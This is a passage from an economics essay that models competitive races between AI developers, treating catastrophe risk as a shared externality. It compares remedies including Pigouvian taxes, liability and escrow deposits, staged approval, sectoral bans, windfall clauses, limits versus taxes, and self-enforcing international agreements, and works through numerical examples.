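With even a 10 per cent chance that nobody deploys, the size of the catastrophe matters again. A player whose AGI is worth 3 would go ahead if a catastrophe meant a loss of 10 and wait if it meant a loss of 100. The cancellation is therefore exact only when q is 100 per cent, although danger still has little effect when q is close to that and the potential loss is modest.

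The chance q also depends on the players. If the AGI is worth 3 and each player is sure that the other will wait, neither wants to deploy, because waiting yields 0 and deploying yields −0.6. If each is sure that the other will deploy, both want to go first. The game then has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the price of anarchy would be calculated from the bad one. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly finds that mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the RAND game describes players deciding whether to start a race, and that once a race is under way, each must expect the other to accelerate. This reply argues for a high q, which is an empirical claim about the rivals. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long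 time, the leader could return to its own break-even threshold.

Waiting can also help by leaving deployment to somebody safer. When the players' AGIs are not equally safe, the threshold in Tan's model is

(I − D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)) / own chance of safety

This is why a player that trusts itself more than its rival hurries. By the same formula, a player that trusts its rival more slows down. If its own AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.9 chance, the threshold is 2.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 10 and 13.75 when the loss is 100. Worry about catastrophe slows a developer only if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, so it has no effect when the two systems are equally dangerous and the rival is certain to deploy.

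In the two-developer example, the developers respond to the danger, because one that slows by one unit spares itself 3 units of harm, whatever the other does. If each unit of speed did 5 units of harm to each developer instead of 3, the race speed would fall from 9 to 7. The planner's speed would fall from 4 to zero, so the race would still be much too fast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models a race that depends on the level of risk, with perpetual racing possible only when the risk is low enough.

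### What a month of delay is worth

Restraint also has value in Gan's model of three competing labs, and the model can be used to estimate how much each force contributes to the race. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

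Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose, so a lab that uses a smaller share of it for capability research is delayed less than one might expect. Cutting that share from a half to a quarter lengthens the lab's takeoff from 18 months to 22.

Running a powerful model carries some danger, and so does training the next one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up over time. At the 5 per cent share, a year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. An extra month therefore means the labs know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability, but also spend longer living with dangerous models. Gan calls the net reduction in danger the value of a month.

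Gan measures the value of a month by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, H, which is the total danger over the whole takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. When labs put half of their computing power into research, the value of a month is 8.3 per cent, so one more month lowers the hazard by 0.083 and the probability from 75 to about 73 per cent.

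In the baseline, each further month of delay is worth less than the one before, because it removes less danger. The value of a month can also be negative. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure, and neither the racing labs nor a regulator would have any reason to slow down.

### Three hurdles for slowing down

A lab goes on slowing until another month is no longer worth what it costs. Gan calls the value at which this happens the hurdle. It comes from a lab's payoff, which is

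probability of survival × e^(−rT) × (prize × chance of winning + B)

T is the month in which the lab finishes, r is the discount rate and B is what the lab is worth without the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and the prize at three times B.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. Each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so a month's delay only postpones the payoff. The delay is worth accepting if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent.

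A lab that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals. In the baseline, each month of delay lowers its odds against a given rival by about 7 per cent. A one-month delay therefore lowers its chance of winning, initially one in three, by about 1.7 percentage points. This reduces its expected payoff by 0.05B, or 2.5 per cent of the 2B it expected before discounting. With discounting included, the loss is 2.75 per cent.

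It also gets less in return. It runs only one of the three dangerous programmes, so delaying by a month reduces the total hazard by only a third as much as a common delay would. It will accept the month only if a third of the value is at least 2.75 per cent, so the value must be at least 8.25 per cent (Gan rounds this to 8.3), which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the lab would lose only 0.25 per cent from a month's delay. It would still count only a third of the benefit, so the hurdle would be 0.75 per cent. The table also includes a case in which the contest remains but each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds.

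| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Race in which each lab counts all its own hazard | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Race with no contest for speed | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Under the common rule, the labs almost stop doing capability research. They still finish in 69 months because by then they have nearly 2,900 times as much computing power as they started with.

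Competition therefore adds 69 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in this scenario, but removing most of that added risk would require a very long delay. If the labs can delay by no more than 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, closing only about 40 per cent of the gap. A government that worries about foreign rivals may find the 40 per cent figure more relevant than the 69 points.

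Gan finds that the number of labs also affects the length of the race and the risk. With two labs instead of three, the race takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 per cent. With four or five, the labs put everything except the safety share into research, and the risk is 81 per cent.

### Splitting the gap between the contest and the externality

A government that wants to close the gap may want to know how much of it comes from the contest and how much from the externality. The split depends on which one it removes first, and the two-developer example shows why.

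Developers race at a speed of 9. Without the prize, they would go at 7. If they kept the prize but counted all the harm they do, they would go at 6. With both corrections, they would go at 4, the planner's optimum. So the prize adds 2 to their speed and the externality adds 3, whichever is removed first.

The welfare loss doesn't divide so neatly between the prize and the externality. At speeds of 9, 7, 6 and 4, total welfare is −9, 7, 12 and 16. Removing the prize first gains 16 of the possible 25, but removing it after the externality gains only 4. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so whichever correction comes first removes the most harmful units of speed.

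In Gan's model, the contest and the externality also multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard has a hurdle three times as high, which triples the effect of the contest. Removing the contest first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Gan averages the contest's share across the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the gap to it.

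The 91 per cent figure applies to a government that can take away the reward for arriving early but can't make labs pay for the danger they create. The 39 per cent figure applies to a government that has already made them pay. The average is a poor guide to what any particular measure would achieve, because no policy corresponds to it.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and adjusts the strength of the contest so that racing labs still choose 50 per cent research.

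| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing lab (% a month) | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap between the race and a common rule (percentage points) | 69 | 21 |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing the contest after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

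The lower risk changes which problem to fix first, as well as the size of the gap. At a risk of 75 per cent, removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap, and removing the externality alone closes 61 per cent. At 25 per cent, removing the contest closes 69 per cent, and removing the externality closes 80 per cent. A government that can fix only one should start with the contest if it believes the higher risk and with the externality if it believes the lower one.

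### What the calibration assumes

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model. Gan takes both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also sets the productivity of safety research from that example, in which a strict regime of safety checks would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treats these numbers as a scenario rather than as estimates. The model's results are the common rule's 69 months and 6 per cent, and the comparison of the two forces.

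Gan also infers the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, then makes the prize sensitive enough to speed for that to be their best choice. Discounting and the externality account for a hurdle of 0.75 per cent, but the labs behave as if it were 8.3 per cent, and Gan attributes the difference to the contest. Other motives could also explain the difference. A lab might hurry because it thinks its own AI would be safer than its rivals', as in Tan's model, or because its leaders want to be first for reasons other than money.

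Or the labs may think AI is less dangerous than the model assumes. Gan finds that if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the externality are enough to push labs past 50 per cent research, even without a contest. Gan, like Jones, cites median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent from AI researchers. Those estimates are not specific to full-speed development, which should be riskier. But if lab leaders have similar figures in mind, the model can explain their haste without a prize. In that case, a regulator that removed the prize would slow the labs less than it hoped.

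The fitted contest also depends heavily on the assumed danger. At 75 per cent risk, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At 25 per cent, the same method implies a multiple of only about 1.12. The commercial value of a head start presumably doesn't depend on how dangerous the modeller thinks AI is. Market evidence, such as how readily customers switch to a better model that arrives later, would help show which multiple is closer to the truth.

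Some of the other assumptions matter less. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule takes 84 months and carries a 4 per cent risk, and removing the contest first still closes about 92 per cent of the gap. But if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, Gan can't find any strength of contest that makes 50 per cent research the labs' best choice. With the baseline strength, they race at the maximum. A short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each extra month spent with a dangerous model is worse, and delay is worth less.

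The labs in the model also choose their research share once and can't react when a rival pulls ahead, and the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the danger continued afterwards, the common rule's 6 per cent would be too low, and the comparison with the race would depend on how much the labs had learned on each path about keeping the finished systems safe.

### The benchmark is the labs' own optimum

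Gan's common rule maximises the combined payoff of the three labs, so the 6 per cent is a joint-profit optimum, not a social planner's choice. It is also a restricted optimum, because every lab has to choose the same research share. A rule that let one lab continue and stopped the other two might do better even on the labs' combined payoff.

The calculation leaves out everyone else's welfare. Including the harm a catastrophe would do to the public would favour an even slower takeoff, while including the benefits to people of having better AI sooner would favour a faster one. Gan doesn't estimate either effect, so the 69 months could be too long or too short for society as a whole.

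The choice of benchmark can considerably change the measured loss from a race. If outsiders suffer 1 unit of harm for every unit of speed, the two developers lose 25 by racing instead of choosing their joint-profit optimum. Everyone together, including the outsiders, loses 36 compared with the world optimum. A government that relied on the developers' figure would underestimate the total loss by almost a third.

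## Turning the optimum into a tax or a liability rule

Once a government knows the planner's optimum, it can try to get developers to choose it themselves. The oldest tool for this is the Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou. The tax on each unit of an activity equals the harm that one more unit would do to others at the optimum.

In the two-developer example, developer 1 goes faster until one more unit of speed adds nothing to its own payoff, at 9 − x₁ = 0. The planner also counts the 5 that each unit takes from developer 2's payoff, so it stops when 9 − x₁ − 5 = 0. If the government charges t for each unit of speed, developer 1 stops when 9 − x₁ − t = 0. With t = 5, this is the planner's condition. Developer 2 faces the same choice, so both go at 4 and the total is 16.

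A government could easily set the tax too low by taxing only the danger. The danger from each unit of speed does 3 units of harm to the rival, but at a tax of 3 both developers go at 6 and the total is only 12. The government has to add 2 for the contest effect, the prize that each unit of speed takes from the rival. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a model of how reliance on AI can make an economy fragile, has a similar optimal tax on AI use. It includes one term for systemic risk and another for an arms race, in which each user raises the standard that the others must meet.

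A tax or liability rule that ignores the competition between labs can leave a high risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, making each lab account for all the hazard it causes still leaves a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 per cent under a common rule.

Measuring harm at the optimum matters whenever harm changes with the amount of activity. On Pigou's narrow road, an extra driver delays each of the x drivers by 1/1,000 of an hour, or x/1,000 hours in total. At the optimum of 500 drivers, this is half an hour, and a toll worth half an hour leads 500 drivers to take the road. Without a toll, all 1,000 take it, and an official who measured the harm then would get a full hour. A toll worth an hour would empty the road, and the drivers would spend 1,000 hours in total, the same as with no toll.

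### Where the money goes and who collects it

The total of 16 assumes that the government returns the revenue. Each developer pays 20 in tax, so if the government kept the money, each would be left with −12, worse than the −4.5 it gets in the race. The developers would then have good reason to oppose the tax, even though it raises the combined payoff of the two developers and the treasury.

The refund must not depend on what the developer itself pays. If the government split the revenue equally between the two developers, each would get back half of its own tax, so a rate of 5 would work like a rate of 2.5 and both would go at 6.5. A fixed refund of 20 avoids this, as does giving each developer's payment to the other, which is close to what a liability rule does. Governments may also want to use the revenue for other purposes, such as funding regulators. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing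 Artificial Intelligence*, argue against treating AI taxes only as Pigouvian corrections.

The right rate also depends on who sets it. Suppose again that each unit of speed does 1 unit of harm to outsiders, half of whom live in each developer's country. A world government would charge 6, and both developers would go at 3. A national government with one developer would charge only 0.5, for the harm to its own outsiders. It would not charge for the 5 that falls on the foreign developer, 2 of which is prize money coming into the country. If both governments do this, the developers go at 8.5. If both developers were in one country, its government would charge 5.5 and they would go at 3.5. A national tax can therefore bring speeds fairly close to the world optimum if the leading developers share a country, but otherwise it slows them very little.

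### When developers think AI is safer than the regulator does

The example assumes that everyone knows how much harm speed does. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study the case where the harm is uncertain and the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

Their model has one developer and two periods. Each user benefits from the developer's algorithm but adds to a harm that falls on the whole population. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited group, and the test may reveal how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer decides whether to sell the algorithm widely or withdraw it.

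A regulator could tax the developer after harm occurs, charging it for the actual amount. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, this works because the developer's expected bill equals the expected harm. But suppose that a release would earn $100 million and the regulator sees a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion in harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so the algorithm should stay off the market. A developer that puts the chance at 1 per cent expects a bill of only $20 million, so it releases the algorithm.

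The regulator could instead charge its own estimate, $200 million, in advance. With a small adjustment for harm the developer expects to suffer itself, this charge leads to the right second-period decision. The size of the trial is harder to correct. An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants to include too many people. In one version of the model, a developer whose estimate of the trial's ratio of benefit to cost is twice the regulator's would run it on four times as many people as the regulator would.

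A tax could correct this too if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But optimists would have to pay more, so every developer would claim to be a pessimist. With a single rate for all, the regulator can at best balance the errors of developers with different beliefs.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process instead. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full release. If it is high, the regulator limits the developer to a trial no larger than the planner would choose, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. Every developer in the model wants a larger trial than the planner would, because none of them counts the harm to the public. They therefore all run the largest trial allowed, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

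This argument against taxes applies only to the size of the trial, and only when the tax is a fixed amount per user. Even with hidden beliefs, a tax gets the second-period decision right, because the regulator charges nothing if the algorithm is worth having and takes all the revenue if it isn't. The paper's appendix describes a tax that reaches the optimum by confiscating revenue unless the developer serves exactly the right number of people, which in practice is a limit on users enforced by the tax office.

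Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the optimum that staged approval implements will reflect that error. Their model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users and ends when the algorithm is withdrawn. These assumptions fit fraud or disinformation better than a system that could do great damage before it has any customers. Where release is irreversible, the two stages become a single decision to allow or forbid it.

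Developers sometimes run limited trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 before a wider release. This example shows that such trials are practical, but not that a company will choose the same trial size as a planner.

### Different taxes for different sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more hopeful about taxes. In their model, firms across the economy choose when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The planner therefore starts with the least dangerous sectors and adopts the technology gradually, over about 40 years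 in one example. If the technology improves faster, adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology can do more damage.

Firms switch too early because they count only part of that damage. A yearly tax on using the technology corrects this if it equals

μ × λ × η × (uncounted damage) / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, adds up the damage over all later years.

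In the paper's example, μ is 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent, η is a half, ρ is 4 per cent and g is 2.6 per cent. In a sector where the yearly damage after a disaster would be four times output and firms count half of it, the uncounted damage is twice output. The tax therefore starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2/0.014, or 71 per cent of output. If g is 3.8 per cent, the tax starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban.

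A government that must tax every sector at the same rate can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. The firms that take the least account of the damage they might cause still adopt first. If those firms are also in the least dangerous sectors, a single well-chosen tax can reach the optimum. But Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax would let the platforms adopt before much safer industries.

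For such cases they propose banning the technology in the most harmful sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen, while letting the others use it. They prove that if firms undercount the damage in every sector, some ban of this kind improves on no regulation, though not necessarily every one. Combining the ban with a uniform tax is better still. The regulator needs a fair idea of which sectors are the most dangerous, but not an exact damage figure for each.

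The case for a ban depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, however few sectors use the technology. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, people learn only by trying the algorithm, so they would learn nothing under a complete ban, and a small trial would be better.

### Charging the winner or paying the loser

Unlike those two models, the one in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a race. Each player expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it is the one to deploy, so the danger does not deter them. Tan works out two ways to make the players wait until the AGI is valuable enough that the planner would deploy it.

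The first is a liability, P, that the leader pays if its AGI proves unsafe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it no longer cancels when a player compares leading with following. If the follower gets none of the prize, players race when the AGI's value is above

(I + (1 − p)P) / p

This threshold equals the planner's, (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p, when P = 2D. As before, I is the cost of deploying, p is the chance that the AGI is safe, and D is each player's loss in a catastrophe.

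This is twice what Pigou's rule would suggest, since the other player loses only D in a catastrophe. A player who is sure its rival will deploy ignores its own loss as well as the rival's, so the liability has to make up for both. If the player thinks the rival will deploy only with probability q, it counts part of its own loss, and the necessary liability falls to (1 + q)D. Stopping a race in which each side is certain the other will deploy therefore takes a liability of 2D, but D would be enough to keep it stopped once each expected the other to wait.

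Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize, so that coming second matters less. The share that brings the race to the planner's threshold is

(1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

The table gives both remedies when deploying costs 1 and the AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player | Planner's threshold | Liability needed | Follower's share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
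| 10 | 6.25 | 20 | 40% |
| 100 | 51.25 | 200 | 49% |

Tan describes both as closing the suicide region, in which players deploy at an expected loss, but they close it in different senses. Suppose each player loses 10 in a catastrophe and the AGI is worth 6.25. With the liability, the leader expects 5 − 6 − 1 = −2, and so does the follower. The leader is still willing to deploy at a loss because following is no better. Total gains and losses balance only when the expected payment of 4 is counted as income for whoever receives it. With a 40 per cent share for the follower, each player expects to break even.

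Sharing the prize is less effective when developers choose how fast to go as well as when to deploy. In the two-developer example, full sharing would remove the contest effect of 2 and lower the speed from 9 to 7. Lowering it further to 4 would still require a tax of 3 for the harm.

### Windfall clauses

With a windfall clause, developers can agree to share the profits from AI before anyone has earned them. Each promises to give away much of any extremely large profit it makes from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study when companies would want to sign one.

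In the model, each company gives up some speed for safety, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. Companies differ in capability, which is how fast they could develop AI without safety precautions, but they all have the same "enmity", which is how much they mind losing. An enmity of 0.5 means that each regards a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know everyone's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A company with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 therefore chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

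Suppose the winner must give away 65 per cent of the prize, and the companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing is then much less bad for a company, and the leader can choose full safety. The leader is now certain of a prize worth about 0.87 to it, counting the share it gives away, where before it had a 40 per cent chance of a prize worth 1. The loser's expected payoff also rises, from 0.2 to about 0.7.

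Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from signing a pledge in many cases, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway only loses by donating. Companies also have to value the causes they donate to. In a typical case with two companies that don't yet know who will lead, pledging the whole prize is worthwhile if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more.

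The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it works only if the winner then pays. Bova and colleagues show that companies would rarely want to withdraw during the race, even after learning who is ahead. But the temptation to back out is greatest after the race, when the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

### No company can pay for a catastrophe

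A more basic problem with liability is that companies could not pay for the worst accidents. If each life is valued at $10 million, an accident that killed 10 million people would cause $100 trillion in damages, nearly the world's yearly output. The company responsible would go bankrupt long before it had paid that much, so liability gives its managers little reason to care whether an accident would kill a hundred thousand people or 10 million. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages.

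Guerreiro and colleagues examine a milder version, in which a developer can never pay more than its sales revenue. A tax on actual harm then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk. A tax on expected harm still leads to the right final release decision, but the developer runs too large a trial. Staged approval works as before because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

Compulsory insurance is another response, since an insurer would charge for the risk in advance. But it works only if insurers are willing to cover that risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from their corporate policies.

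Tan's reply is to have the developer put the money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying. The developer would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This avoids having to collect the money after a catastrophe that ends the world. The sum is also smaller than Tan's 2D, because a developer that breaks the rule is certain to lose the deposit. In the example with a loss of 10, losing 4 for certain deters as much as a one-in-five chance of owing 20.

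Even so, no deposit could match a fifth of the cost of human extinction. Tan accepts that 2D is impossible in such cases and recommends imposing as much liability as a regulator can extract, because any liability raises the threshold. In the same example, a liability of 5 doubles the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5. The plan also depends on whoever issues the certificates. If developers get their deposit back by obtaining a certificate, the inspector decides what they may deploy, and the scheme becomes much like Guerreiro and colleagues' approval plus a large fine.

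### The first developer and the followers

The example can tax a speed of 4 directly, but a real tax office needs something it can measure. Computing power is the usual candidate, and a tax on it has gained support. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) opposes the tax but quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying that it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months".

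Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because safety research uses it too. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models identical competitors and finds that a tax on computing power makes AI safer if safety needs a growing share of resources as systems become more capable, but more dangerous if safety gets easier relative to performance as budgets grow. Governments could exempt safety research from the tax. Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that tax policy could become a powerful tool for safer AI, given how little developers invest in safety. But an exemption would also reward companies for relabelling ordinary research as safety research.

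James Lester raises a different objection in a comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to tax the training of large models. The first company to train a more powerful model may do far more harm than those that follow, because it moves the frontier, whereas each motorist adds the same harm and can sensibly be charged the same. Lester suggests taxing only models near the state of the art, for example those with at least 30 per cent as many parameters as the leading one.

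Charging followers less has its own drawback. Suppose training a new model is worth 4 units to each of two companies. The first to train it does 10 units of harm to the public, and the second adds 2.5. The best outcome is that neither trains it. If the tax equals the harm each company adds, a company that expects its rival to hold back faces a tax of 10 and holds back too. But a company that expects its rival to go ahead faces a tax of 2.5 and also goes ahead. Both can therefore end up training the model, even though each pays a tax equal to the harm it adds, given what the other has done. A flat tax of 5 would stop both companies, whatever they expected.

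*Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) proves a general version of this. When marginal harm falls as more people join in, a Pigouvian tax can leave a bad equilibrium alongside the good one, and there is no limit to how much worse it can be. If the highest marginal harm is at most H times the lowest, the best flat tax is the geometric mean of the two, and it keeps the total cost within √H times the optimum. For marginal harms of 10 and 2.5, that tax is 5. With a Pigouvian tax, the worst case grows in proportion to H. If marginal harm rises with use, as it does on a crowded road, a Pigouvian tax has only the good equilibrium.

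### Tax or limit?

All these taxes require numbers that governments don't have. One alternative is to limit speed directly. With perfect information a limit of 4 and a tax of 5 give the same result, so the choice between them depends on what the regulator is unsure about. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the comparison in 1974, and Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out the formula. For the speed of a developer, it becomes

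advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (b − h) / (2b²)

Here b is how steeply the developer's marginal benefit falls as it speeds up, h is how steeply the marginal harm to others rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal benefit. A tax is better than a limit if b is larger than h, and worse if b is smaller.

In the two-developer example, b is 1, and h is 0 because each unit of speed harms the rival by the same 5. Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether the benefit of each unit of speed is 2 higher or 2 lower than it thinks, so that σ² is 4. The right speed is then either 6 or 2. A tax of 5 per unit leads the developer to the right speed in both cases, because the developer knows its own benefit and the tax equals the harm. A limit of 4 is wrong by 2 in either case and loses 2 units of welfare per developer.

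Now suppose that the marginal harm is still 5 at a speed of 4 but rises steeply, by 3 with each extra unit of speed. The right speed is now 3.5 or 4.5, which is close to 4 because going much faster is very dangerous. Under the tax of 5, the developer still chooses 2 or 6, and the average loss is 4.5. Under the limit of 4, the loss is 0.5. Macmillan's *When Quantity Mechanisms Are Preferable to Price Mechanisms* gives a similar case, in which a regulator underestimates what it costs farmers to use less fertiliser. A limit then leaves the water slightly too clean, but a tax allows far too much pollution.

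A government should prefer a limit if the danger climbs quickly beyond some level of speed or capability, and a tax if the danger rises gently. Weitzman's comparison assumes a single tax rate. A tax that rose with the marginal harm could do better than either a limit or a single-rate tax, but the regulator would need to know the whole harm curve.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. It makes both policies worse by the same amount, because a developer responds to its own benefits and to the tax, and neither changes when AI turns out to be more dangerous than the regulator thought. This holds only if uncertainty about the harm is unrelated to uncertainty about the developer's benefits. For AI the two may well be related, since a more capable system could be both more profitable and more dangerous, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Developers under a tax would then go fastest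 when speed did the most harm, which is a reason to lean towards limits.

### Setting a standard and pricing towards it

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, propose a way to set a pollution charge without estimating marginal damage, which is hard to quantify. The government chooses an acceptable level of pollution, sets a charge, and adjusts it until polluters meet the standard. Baumol and Oates don't claim that the result is optimal overall.

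Their method does meet the standard at the lowest cost. Suppose the government wants the two developers' speeds to add up to 8, and that speed is worth 4 more per unit to developer 2 than in the original example. With a charge of 7, developer 1 chooses 2 and developer 2 chooses 6. Limiting each to 4 would give the same combined speed and the same harm, but the total would be 4 lower, because the limit would slow the developer that gains more from speed.

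Another advantage of the method in a race is that the regulator doesn't have to measure the contest effect. In the original example, a regulator that starts with a charge of 3 for the harm will see both developers going at a speed of 6. It will then raise the charge until they slow to 4, which happens at a charge of 5. The regulator does need a sensible standard, which could come from a computed optimum or a ceiling on risk.

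The weakness is that a regulator has to adjust the charge by trial and error, which takes time. If a charge on river pollution starts too low, the river is dirtier than it should be for a year or two. In Gan's scenario the race takes 18 months, so a regulator would have time for only a few corrections. A system released while the charge was too low might also be impossible to withdraw.

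## Using the optimum as the target of an agreement

A tax works only where a government can collect it, and nobody can tax rival states. Parties with no authority above them can reach the planner's optimum only by agreeing on it. Because nobody can compel them to keep the agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party prefers keeping it to breaking it.

Such an agreement has to make each party better off joining than staying out (the participation condition) and, once it has joined, better off keeping its promise than breaking it (the compliance condition).

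In the two-developer example, an agreement to go at a speed of 4 meets the participation condition, because each developer gets 8 with it and −4.5 without it. But if the developers choose their speeds only once, the agreement fails the compliance condition, because a developer that breaks it gets 20.5 and leaves its partner with −17.

### Holding the target with a threat

The developers have more reason to comply if they choose their speeds again in every period. Suppose they agree to go at 4 until somebody goes faster, after which both race at 9 for good. Let δ be the weight that a developer gives to the next period's payoff compared with the present one's. A developer that always keeps the agreement gets

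8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ)

A developer that breaks it gets 20.5 now and −4.5 in every later period, which comes to

20.5 − 4.5δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.5 − 4.5δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 20.5 − 25δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Cheating gains 12.5 once and loses 12.5 in every later period. At δ = 0.5, all later periods together count as much as the present one, so the gain and loss are equal.

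The threat is credible in one sense, because racing at 9 is each developer's best choice when the other races. But after a breach, both would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep to the agreement.

Less ambitious targets are easier to hold. For an agreed speed of x, the same calculation gives

δ ≥ (9 − x)/10

Developers can hold a speed of 6 if they weigh the next period at 0.3 or more. A weight of 0.3 is too low to hold the planner's target of 4, but a speed of 6 closes 84 per cent of the gap between the race and the optimum. Holding a speed of 3, the world optimum when outsiders also suffer harm, requires a weight of at least 0.6.

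The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which to retaliate. If there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody wins the race for good before the others can respond, δ is at most 0.4, however much the developers care about the future. If everybody knows which period is the last, the developers will race in it whatever happened before, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. The threat of retaliation then has no force in the period before that either, and by the same reasoning the agreement fails in every period back to the first.

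Slow detection has a similar effect. If a breach goes unnoticed for n periods, the cheat collects 20.5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5. With a weight of δ = 0.9, the agreement holds with a delay of six periods but not seven.

### Why big treaties tend to be weak

Participation gets harder as the number of parties grows. Scott Barrett studied this in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In one of the paper's models, the countries that sign a treaty choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, and every other country does what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no signatory would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that a stable treaty can have many members only when countries would gain little from full cooperation compared with none.

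A version of the developers' game with ten players shows why. Each developer still gets 9x − x²/2 from its own speed, but each unit of speed now takes 0.5 from each of the nine others. If all ten choose a speed of 9, each gains 40.5 from its own speed and loses 40.5 because of the others' speed, which leaves it with 0. A planner would set every speed at 4.5, and each developer would get about 10.1.

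Suppose all ten developers agree to that. If one leaves and races at 9, the other nine speed up slightly, to 5, because they no longer count the harm they do to the one that left. The leaver gets 18. More developers leave for the same reason, until only three remain. They go at 8 and get 0.5 each, while the seven that left race at 9 and get 1.5 each. The total gain from the treaty is then 12, out of a possible 101.

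The limit of three doesn't depend on how dangerous speed is. If each unit of speed takes d from every other developer, a member of a group of k gains

d² × (k − 1)(3 − k)/2

by staying in rather than leaving. This is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for any larger number. Doubling the harm quadruples what full cooperation would gain, from 101 to 405, but the treaty still has three members and still achieves only 12 per cent of it.

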